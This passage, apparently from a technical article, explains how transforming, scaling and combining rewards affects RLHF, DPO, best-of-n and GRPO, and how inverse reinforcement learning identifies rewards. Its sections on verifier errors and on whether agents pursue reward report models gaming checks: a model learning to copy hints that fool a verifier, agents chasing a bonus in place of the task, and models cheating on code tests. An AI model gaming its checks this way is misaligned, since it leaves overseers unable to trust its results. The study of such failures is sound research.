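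Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if RLHF's best policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. That isn't the case in the table's last column, where the rewards are 2 and 1. But this condition seems to be about whether the solution the two methods share is a good one. With unlimited comparisons in which people choose the better response 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at the same policy that is best under RLHF, which gives that response a probability of 23%. More practically, Yang and colleagues point out that a developer who wants the preferred response to have the higher probability has to require it separately, and they propose a constraint that does this.

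Another problem is that limited data don't fix the reward's scale. If each pair of responses has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implied rewards tended towards infinity.

An offset is harmless only if it applies to every response to the prompt, and comparisons usually cover just a few. Suppose the reference policy gives 30% to each of two responses that people compared, and 40% to everything else. A policy that gives the pair 60% and 30% has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 6% and 3%, because both ratios are 2 to 1. The second policy puts 91% of its probability on responses outside the comparison. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, describe this weakness in a related method for control tasks, where the loss gave too much weight to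 actions outside the data. The method's designers reduced the problem by giving the less preferred behaviour a smaller weight, so that adding the same offset to both behaviours' scores changed the loss.

### Selection by order alone

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model produces n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the reward doesn't change which response is returned, even if the transformation differs between prompts.

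*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the probability that best-of-n returns each response from the order of the responses. A response is returned if it is among the n samples and none of them ranks higher. If the model produces each of two responses half the time, best-of-four returns the better one unless all four samples are the worse one, which gives 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. If the model produces the better response only 10% of the time, the figure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Rewards of 2 and 1, 6 and 3, or 2 and 1.999 all give these results. The number of samples now controls how strongly the better response is favoured, as the reward's scale did under the KL penalty, and it takes sixteen samples to raise the 34% to 81%.

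*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the expected quality of best-of-n depends on the reward model only through the average true quality of responses at each rank. One pool of scored responses is therefore enough to estimate the results for every n up to the pool's size, however the reward model spaces its scores.

Best-of-n only needs a reward model that ranks responses correctly. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that developers can obtain one from comparisons between the best of n samples and an independently drawn response. With ideal fitting, the learned reward ranks every pair of responses as the true reward does, and the data determine it up to an offset that depends on the prompt. But a correct ranking doesn't determine how a KL-penalised policy will behave, because that depends on how much the rewards of different responses differ.

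*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a *calibrated reward*, which replaces each response's score with the probability that the response beats a random one from the reference policy, counting ties as half. Calibrated rewards lie between 0 and 1 and don't change under any strictly increasing transformation of the original score. Training on them with a KL penalty gives the best trade-off between divergence from the reference policy and the *win rate*, the chance of beating a reference response.

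The logarithm of the calibrated reward is another natural choice. With this reward, the KL-penalised policy is proportional to π_ref × c^(1/β), where c is the response's calibrated reward. Best-of-n selection gives the policy n × π_ref × cⁿ⁻¹ when ties have negligible probability. The two policies are the same when β = 1/(n − 1), so the target policy for training with β = 1/3 is the best-of-four policy.

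The best transformation depends on how responses will be sampled after training. Balashankar and colleagues studied models whose users would apply best-of-n, and models facing attackers who resample until they get a harmful response, which is in effect *worst-of-n*. For best-of-four, they found that exp(10c) was close to ideal because it rewards improvements among the best responses, and only the best sample will count. For worst-of-four, −exp(−10c) was close to ideal because it rewards improvements among the worst responses. In experiments with Google's PaLM-2 models, they estimated each calibrated reward from 100 sampled responses. Compared with the best existing methods, this raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation, and the worst-of-four win rate by up to 5% on harmlessness. A larger model judged the responses, so the figures don't measure human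 preferences directly.

Even without resampling, raw Bradley–Terry rewards can strongly favour one response over another that is almost as good. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that people would prefer to a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice the difference, but with β = 1 the raw rewards multiply the odds in favour of the second response by 10. Wang and colleagues instead use log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. This is the log of the probability that the response beats the reference answer, and it multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

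With this transformation, the offset that depends only on the prompt affects the policy again. With rewards of 2 and 1, β = 1 and an even reference policy, log σ(r) gives the better response a probability of 55%. Adding 5 to both rewards first moves them to the flat part of the curve, and the probability falls to 50%. Comparisons don't determine the offset, so applying log σ to raw rewards makes the result depend on an arbitrary number. Subtracting r_ref first removes the offset. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtracting r_ref alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, and log σ alone made results worse. Using both gave higher win rates at every distance from the reference policy. The models also relied less on shortcuts that the reward model scored too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

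### Adding rewards together

In the drinks machine example, doubling the agent's own scores changed its choice once it also received a bonus for tea. The same can happen when a developer adds two rewards together. Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response B scores 1 and 2. A wins by 4 to 3, but if we triple the safety scores, B wins by 7 to 6. The multiplier sets how much helpfulness the agent will give up for a point of safety, and the choice switches when it passes 2. An agent that cared only about safety would choose B with or without the multiplier.

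Adding a constant to every safety score still has no effect when the agent sums the scores. If it instead judged each response by its lower score, A and B would tie at 1. Adding 1 to both safety scores would then raise A's lower score to 2 and leave B's at 1, so the agent would prefer A.

The scale of a learned reward partly reflects how consistent its labellers were. If people pick the safer of two responses 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap between the responses is 2. If less careful labellers pick it 73% of the time, the gap is 1. A developer who adds a safety reward to a helpfulness reward may therefore halve the weight on safety without choosing to, because the labelling was careless. Calibrating each reward before adding them would remove such differences in scale when they don't change the order of responses. The developer would still have to decide whether moving up ten percentiles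 in safety is worth the same as moving up ten in helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues recommend adding the log σ(r − r_ref) terms. If people's judgements of the two properties are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in both respects. If the reference scores are 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, B meets both exactly, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A beats the helpfulness reference with probability 0.88 and the safety reference with probability 0.27, so its probability is 0.24 and B narrowly wins. With reference scores of 2 and 1 instead, A wins by 0.37 to 0.20. The reference answers now set the trade-off, and they are probably easier to discuss than weights because a developer can read them and judge whether they are good enough.

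A sum of raw rewards lets a strong score in one respect make up for a weak score in another. In Wang and colleagues' example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference answer on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw totals are equal, but the transformed totals favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 in the odds. Wang and colleagues tested the method by training models to be both helpful and harmless, and by best-of-n selection with up to 191 samples. It beat a weighted sum of raw rewards in both settings, even after they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the weighted sum. Applying the transformation to the final total would not change which sample best-of-n selects, so the improvement there must come from transforming the parts before adding them.

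Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, transform rewards using a curve from economics that gives extra reward less and less weight above a chosen threshold and multiplies the penalty for each point lost below it. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters, transforming only the harmlessness reward, with a doubled penalty below the threshold and a logarithm above it. In comparisons that didn't end in a tie, an automated judge preferred this model to one trained on the sum of the untransformed rewards 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% of the time on helpfulness.

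When they removed the extra penalty, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model began to dodge questions. Removing the diminishing returns made little difference. The plain sum gave both rewards equal weight, so some of the gain may come from weighting harmlessness more heavily rather than from the shape of the curve. Wang and colleagues searched over weights, so their comparison is more informative on this point.

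### Dominated terms

A term in a sum can have so little weight that it affects choices only by breaking ties. A term is *dominated* if the largest difference it can make between two options is less than the smallest non-zero difference between options in the total of the other terms. For example, if a response earns a whole number of points for helpfulness plus a brevity bonus between 0 and 0.9, an agent that takes the highest-scoring option will never choose a less helpful response over a more helpful one. The bonus affects its choice only when two or more responses tie for most helpful.

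Ties can become more common as a model finds more correct answers, even if the objective stays the same. Suppose a maths problem is worth 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a small bonus for brevity. The bonus doesn't affect which answer scores highest while the model can find only one correct answer. Once it can find twenty, they all tie on correctness, and the shortest scores highest because only the bonus separates them.

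Chance can shrink the gap in expected score between two responses. A response certain to earn 3 points for helpfulness beats one certain to earn 2, whatever their lengths. But if the second response has an 80% chance of earning 3 and a 20% chance of earning 2, its expected score is 2.8, and a brevity bonus of 0.9 puts it ahead of a long response that earns 3. Bonuses can also add up over a series of choices. If losing a point of helpfulness on one response lets an agent be brief on two, it collects 1.8 in bonuses, which more than makes up for the lost point.

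Under a KL penalty, a reward term meant only to break ties also affects the odds of responses that aren't tied. With a penalty coefficient of β = 1, a bonus of 0.9 multiplies a response's odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, however much more helpful another response is. A developer who wants a term to act only as a tie-breaker has to make it small compared with β as well as with the other terms.

### Slack constraints

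Designers can also give an agent a limit instead of a weight. Suppose the agent at the drinks machine still scores coffee, tea and water at 10, 6 and 0, but may spend no more than £5 a morning on average. Coffee costs £3, tea £2 and water nothing, so the agent buys coffee every morning and stays below the limit. A constraint is *slack* when the best policy stays below the limit in this way. Changing the limit to £4 or £1,000, or deleting it, doesn't change what the agent does.

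The standard way to analyse a constraint is to replace it with a price. The agent maximises its expected score minus λ times its expected spending, where the number λ ≥ 0 is the *Lagrange multiplier*. At the best policy,

λ × (limit − expected spending) = 0.

If the agent spends less than the limit, λ must therefore be zero, and the constraint drops out of what the agent maximises.

Suppose the price of coffee rises to £6. Buying it every morning would break the limit, so the agent does best to buy coffee on 75% of mornings and tea on the rest, which costs £5 on average and scores 9. The multiplier has risen from 0 to 1. With a multiplier of 1, coffee is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and tea is worth 6 − 2 = 4, so the agent is willing to mix them. Raising the limit by 40p would raise its average score by 0.4. If a designer had deleted the limit because it had never affected the agent's behaviour, the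 agent would now spend £6 every morning.

Multipliers can also work as reward weights. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) first require an agent to match a demonstrator's average on certain features of behaviour, such as how often the demonstrator visits a given place. When they combine these requirements into a single objective, the multipliers become the weights on the features in a reward function. A feature with a multiplier of zero contributes nothing to that reward.

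Scaling a reward can change an agent's behaviour when the designer fixes the weight on a penalty, but not when the designer sets a limit. Doubling the drink scores while keeping the £5 limit doubles λ to 2 and leaves the agent's purchases the same. If the designer had fixed λ at 1 instead, doubling the scores would have made the agent buy coffee every morning. In RLHF, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose a developer instead limits the KL divergence to about 0.11, its value for the policy with probability 0.73 in the even example. Doubling the rewards then doubles the multiplier from 1 to 2, and the probability stays at 0.73. If the developer raises the limit above log 2, or about 0.69, it no longer constrains the policy, and the best policy is to give the better response every time.

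## Changes that affect training but not the best policy

Theorems about optimal policies aren't enough to predict what a trained agent does. The agent may never try the best action, as in the example of the drink behind a button it never pressed. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and the network may be unable to represent the best policy.

Potential shaping preserves the best policy however bad the potential is. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) confirmed this in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, using a three-state test with potentials up to twenty times the size of the task's reward. They concluded that a bad potential can only slow learning. However, it can slow learning so much that the agent never learns the task.

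### Shaping as a starting estimate

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking each action in each state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners, one that receives potential shaping and one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. If both go through the same steps, each update changes their estimates by the same amount. This is because shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's reward, and the Φ terms in the second learner's estimates at s′ and s add the same amount inside the brackets.

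In the chain from the section on shaping, the agent moves from Start to Middle, where it can turn back or go on to Goal for a reward of 10. Let Middle have a potential of 3, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. After each learner has gone to Middle and turned back once, the tables are:

| Estimate | Shaping, estimates start at 0 | No shaping, estimates at Middle start at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start, go to Middle | 1.35 | 1.35 |
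| Middle, turn back | −0.89 | 2.11 |
| Middle, go on | 0 | 3 |

Both learners now estimate that going on is worth 0.89 more than turning back. Most learners choose by the differences between their estimates for the actions in a state, so these two will act with the same probabilities from here on. This is true whether they are greedy, occasionally act at random, or follow the Boltzmann rule. As before, a satisficer with a fixed threshold is an exception.

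A designer can therefore move a term from the reward function to the starting table without changing what the agent does. Someone who read only the second learner's reward function would find nothing about Middle.

The potential does change early behaviour. With no shaping and all estimates starting at zero, turning back leaves the estimates for both actions at Middle at zero. With a potential of 3, a greedy learner that turned back once goes on at its next visit. With a potential of −3, turning back has the higher estimate after the first try and keeps it, so a greedy learner that starts by turning back will do so forever, even though finishing is still the best policy and still worth 9. If the learner sometimes acts at random, it will eventually reach Goal and correct its estimates.

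In a large environment, that correction can take a very long time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time a learner needs to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its estimates start too low. The growth is only polynomial if the estimates start high and the environment is deterministic, because the learner moves on to an untried action whenever one turns out worse than estimated.

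The equivalence depends on storing the estimates in a table. A developer who trains a neural network usually can't find starting parameters that add exactly Φ(s) to every estimate, and Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open. A potential that changes during training has no equivalent starting table either, because the designer sets the starting values only once.

### Equal accuracy, different speeds

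Developers usually train language models by policy gradient, which samples responses and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a prompt has a good, a fair and a terrible response. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0.99 and −1. Both rank the responses correctly, and without a KL penalty they have the same best policy.

If the starting policy gives the good response half the time and the fair one almost all the rest, the initial push towards the good response is proportional to the difference between the two scores, so it is 100 times weaker with the second reward model. If the starting policy instead divides its responses between fair and terrible, the push towards the fair response is stronger with the second model, because those two scores differ by 1.99 instead of 1.

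*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses from the current policy. In the first case it is 0.25 for one model and 0.000025 for the other. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. It also constructs an extreme case in which training the policy is arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, but fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly and scores one good response far above everything else.

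In the paper's main experiment, a large reward model stood in for human judgement. The researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on five imperfect reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of its responses correctly. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. After they put all the models on the same scale, the sixth had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did.

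Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The exact correlations don't mean much, because there were only six models and one was built to make the point. More surprisingly, training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward for the first couple of passes. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall.

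### Rewards relative to a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It replaces each reward Rᵢ with an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Adding a constant to every reward in the group raises the mean by the same amount. Multiplying them all by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. For example, rewards of (2, 1, 1, 2), (7, 6, 6, 7) and (20, 10, 10, 20) all give advantages of (1, −1, −1, 1). Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, prove the same for a variant that scores individual reasoning steps, and the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt.

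Shift and scale are therefore inert in this algorithm. This holds even with a KL penalty, provided that the developer applies the penalty separately and doesn't subtract it from the reward first. Doubling every reward would have changed the best policy under the penalised objective, but GRPO cancels the doubling before the penalty comes in. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the cancellation fails for extremely small rewards.)

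Normalising also changes what the algorithm maximises across prompts. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, GRPO in effect maximises an increasing function of the probability p of a correct answer (*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, 2025). For large groups, this function is 2 arcsin √p. It has the same best policy as p itself when there is one prompt, but might not when one network handles several. Suppose the network can either solve two problems 75% of the time each, or solve one 99% of the time and the other 50%. The first option has the higher average, but the second has the higher total after the transformation, by 4.51 to 4.19. A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

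Dividing by the standard deviation helps with the good, fair and terrible responses. In a group that contains only good and fair ones, both reward models now give identical advantages, so the hundredfold difference in speed disappears. But a gap of 0.01 might be noise, and the division magnifies noise as much as a real difference. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward came from a learned model.

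If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. Agrawal and colleagues found that, before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters received no reward on 46% of the problems in a standard mathematics dataset. After one pass of GRPO, the figure was still 40%.

In such groups, a term meant only to break ties can determine every attempt's advantage. Suppose a success earns a reward of 10, but all four attempts fail and differ only in their bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, about as large as those in a group with one success and three failures. Dividing the bonuses by ten wouldn't change these advantages.

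Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this in training. Language-model agents attempted household tasks in a text-based simulator. They received a reward of 10 for success and a bonus, totalling at most 0.1 per episode, when their predictions of the next observation improved. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Their final success rate never exceeded 1%, even when the bonus was cut to about a third or a tenth of its full size. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to its level without the bonus.

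The shaping theorem doesn't apply to the bonus, even though the bonus looked like potential shaping. The theorem assumes a potential that doesn't depend on the policy, and this potential was the accuracy of the agent's own predictions. Still, nobody who compared the bonus's possible total of 0.1 with a reward of 10 would have expected the bonus to decide the outcome.

### When the objective is tied

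An objective can also give the same score to two kinds of behaviour when the developer wants only one of them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training with an automatic checker, or *verifier*, that gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to the rest. Their verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The expected reward is the probability of acceptance, so a policy that is always correct and one that always hacks both score 1.

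In the language-model experiment, each prompt gives six digits, all 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the answer for 122112 is 122121121221. A response is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a twelve-digit hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint is a hack that passes the verifier with an incorrect answer.

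Moya and colleagues first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of demonstrations: 30% correct, 30% copying the hint and 40% with a wrong last digit. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, sampling eight responses to each of two prompts per round. They averaged the results over five runs:

| On test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
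| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks, as a share of accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs went the same way. So did runs from a second mixture of demonstrations, in which correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The verifier rewarded correct answers and hacks equally, so something outside the objective determined which the policy learned. Moya and colleagues identify two influences. First, hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a policy that already hacks often gets a stronger push towards hacking. Second, different kinds of response depend on the same network parameters, so when training makes rejected responses less likely, it tends to make similar responses less likely too. The rejected demonstrations here were correct answers with the last digit changed, so training against them may also have made the model less likely to work the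 answer out.

They tested the first influence in a simpler setting, where they could set the starting policy directly. The verifier accepted two thirds of responses at the start. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted responses, training raised both reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout training. The reward was the same in all three cases.

The starting policy also mattered in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which ran four cycles of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and training a policy. Policies that restarted from the original model each cycle did reliably well, but those that continued from earlier policies often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit flaws in the first reward model. The reward model also changed between cycles, so this comparison isolates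 the effect of the starting policy less well.

A developer can't detect hacks from the verifier's scores. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are hacks. Information from outside the verifier helps. When they checked whether accepted responses were actually correct and added a correction against the hacks they found, correctness reached 97.2% from the same starting point. Checking only a quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, still gave 95.2%.

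### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

The model that learned to copy hints received plenty of reward, but it wasn't necessarily trying to get reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents generally won't try to get reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment.

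Its first premise is that reward, in these methods, strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action. If a robot puts rubbish in a bin while its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, the update strengthens those computations. It strengthens computations about reward only if the network was already performing them and they contributed to the action.

Some theorems guarantee that a learner converges to the policy with the most reward, so Turner's next premise is that their conditions don't hold in practice. The theorems require the learner to explore everything. A person who learned that way would have to try every drug, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent that never presses its own reward button isn't reinforced for pressing it.

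The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that limited exploration isn't enough, because it would teach an agent to value the task instead of the reward only if the two coincided almost perfectly during training. Lukas Finnveden added that they don't coincide that closely for a model that learns from human ratings, since it can nearly always do slightly better by working out which response the rater will score highest. This seems the most serious objection for language models, because their rewards have flaws of this kind.

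Turner also rejects the argument that training selects agents for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that goes with reward in training, and does so equally. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but that isn't most people's main aim. Christiano thought a capable system that chose actions by their expected reward would tend to outperform one that just tried to do the task, so training would favour it over time. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that other pressures, such as regularisation, can outweigh a small advantage in reward. He would have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily".

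The last premise is that an agent that already cares about tidy rooms would avoid the reward button, because it would foresee that pressing the button would make it care about something else. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent that could predict this could also predict the reward, and would pursue it. Turner replied that people recognised that vices are self-reinforcing long before they knew anything about reward circuits in the brain.

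Language models have since learned to cheat on tests of their code, which looks like evidence against Turner. In a review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi counts such cheating as a real example of reward-seeking and expects more of it, but still endorses the essay's basic point that it isn't true by definition that agents seek reward. Turner replies in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that his claim was never about models gaming their specifications. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes between a model learning a behaviour because a faulty reward reinforced it and a model cheating on a task given in its prompt, either of which can happen without the other.

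The hint-copying model's high reward doesn't show whether it learned to copy hints or to do whatever satisfies the verifier. Both behaviours earned the reward in training, because every hint ended in the right two digits. If a hint ended in the wrong two digits, a model that had learned to copy hints would still copy and lose the reward, while one that had learned to satisfy the verifier would work out the last two digits and could ignore the other ten.

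A reward is "the agent's objective" in the sense that the training algorithm is designed to increase it. The claim that the trained agent will pursue that reward in a new situation is a prediction, and high reward in training is only weak evidence for it. To test the prediction, an observer needs situations in which the behaviour that earned reward in training no longer earns it, but some other behaviour does.

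The same applies to changes in the reward. The definition of inert still works for trained agents, but only if the decision rule is the whole training procedure, including the algorithm, the starting policy and the data.

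## Inferring a reward from behaviour and using it elsewhere

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, so it can't detect a change to the reward that leaves the observed behaviour the same.

Any reward that produces the same behaviour is enough to imitate an agent where it already works. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that people often want the agent's actual reward because they hope to predict what it will do when circumstances change. Economists hope to do this too. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past sales couldn't show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car buyers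 wanted and simulated how they would respond to other tax rates.

### What each kind of data reveals

The robot in the earlier example gets a reward of 1 for staying in the kitchen, 3 for staying in the hall and 0 for moving, with a discount factor of 0.5. If it always acts optimally, an observer who sees its whole policy learns only which action is best in each room.

We can learn even less from recordings, because they cover only the states the agent visits. Assuming we know the other three rewards, if the robot starts in the kitchen and leaves, staying there must earn less than 1.5. If it starts in the hall, it never leaves the hall, and staying in the kitchen could earn anything below 6. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards in unvisited states can take any values that don't make those states worth visiting.

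A robot that makes mistakes, like the noisy agent at the drinks machine, reveals more about its reward than one that doesn't, provided the observer knows its decision rule. Suppose the robot applies the Boltzmann rule, with a temperature of 1, to the return from taking each action and then acting optimally. In the kitchen, leaving is worth 3 and staying 2.5, so it leaves 62% of the time. In the hall, staying is worth 6 and leaving 1.5, so it stays 99% of the time. The observer can calculate the gaps of 0.5 and 4.5 from these percentages. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. The policy therefore determines everything about the reward that affects the ranking of policies. It also determines the reward's scale, because the observer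 knows the temperature.

Developers often collect comparisons instead, by showing people two recordings of behaviour and asking which is better. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so that they make more mistakes when the two returns are close. If they can compare fragments of any length, they can compare a single step with a fragment of no steps, which has a return of zero. If they prefer the step 88% of the time, its reward must be log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Repeating this for every step gives the whole reward function, except the rewards for transitions that can't happen.

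Few people could say whether half a second of driving is better than nothing. If they can compare only complete trajectories from the agent's possible starting states, the data show differences in return but not absolute values. The data then determine everything about the reward that preferences over lotteries of trajectories would, plus its scale.

Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones, and how much less depends on the environment. Suppose an agent can repeat two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1.9 and a discount factor of 0.9. Doing the first action twice returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so people who never make mistakes will judge it equal to doing the second action once, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. But if the task ends after the agent takes one drink from the machine, error-free comparisons show only that coffee beats tea, tea beats water, and water is no better than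 no drink. Scores of 10, 6 and 0 would produce the same comparisons as 10, 9.9 and 0. Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories leave at least the reward's scale undetermined, and Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what else they fail to determine.

Noise helps because the error rate measures how far apart two options are, while a perfect judge shows only which is better. The estimated gap depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose people prefer one recording to another 73% of the time, and in a second pair they prefer one 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in the second pair is 6.9 times as large. If the errors come from normally distributed noise, it is 5 times as large. If they come from people pressing the wrong button at a rate unrelated to how close the options are, the percentages don't measure the gaps. The observer also needs to show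 each pair many times to measure the percentages.

### The same limit in econometrics

Economists reached the same limit with a different model. In their models of repeated choice, known as dynamic discrete choice, the agent always takes the best action, but the reward for each action includes a random part that the agent sees and the researcher doesn't. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, a common assumption in the field, this agent chooses with exactly the same probabilities as a noisy agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. Someone who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether an agent is erratic or is responding to part of the reward they can't see.

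In both models, the policy satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, and λ sets how noisy the choices are. These values differ slightly from the robot's above, because they allow for noise in later choices too, but Skalse and colleagues' result covers both cases. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(S′)], we can solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(S′)].

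The observer can measure π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing V with any function of the state gives a reward that produces the same policy, and that no other reward does. Each choice of V gives a different potential shaping. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had established the equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

Setting V to zero gives the reward λ log π, the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities scaled by λ. An agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead, since every state is worth the same to it. This is unlikely to be the observed agent's real reward, but *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that it gives the correct difference in return between any two policies in the same environment. The paper sets λ to 1 because choices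 alone can't separate the noise from the scale of the reward.

Economists usually go further by fixing the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and the researcher supplies its cost. This supplies the one missing fact per state, so the rest of the reward can be worked out. Kang calls fixing the anchor a normalisation and says it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can fit the data perfectly and still give wrong predictions.

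The robot shows how both can be right. Suppose a researcher assumes, correctly, that moving earns nothing in either room. The observed percentages then lead to the original rewards. A researcher who assumes instead that staying earns nothing gets a different set, and a third set comes from treating the robot as if it never looked ahead:

| Assumption | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in hall | Leave hall | Leaves kitchen, door working | Tries to leave, door jammed |
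|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving earns 0 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 62% | 27% |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5 | 62% | 73% |
| No looking ahead | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 | 62% | 62% |

All three rewards fit everything the robot does while the door works. When the door jams, the robot stays in the kitchen even if it tries to leave, and the rewards predict different behaviour. The anchor is harmless as long as the transition probabilities stay the same.

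### Watching the agent in a second environment

A second environment can often settle the matter. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when it can't: if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same reward, no observer can identify the original. Cao and colleagues turn this into a test. Let the two environments have discount factors γ and γ̃, and let E and Ẽ average over the next state in each. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if

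w(s) − γE[w(S′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(S′)] for every state and action

only when w or w̃ is constant. If the pair passes this test, and the agent has the same reward in both environments, its two policies determine that reward up to an added constant.

The jammed door passes the test. With the door jammed, both actions leave the robot in the kitchen, so its choice there depends only on the immediate rewards. If it tries to leave 27% of the time, trying to leave must earn 1 less than staying. Of the rewards in the table, only the correct one fits both sets of observations. Any other reward that fits them differs from it by the same amount for every action.

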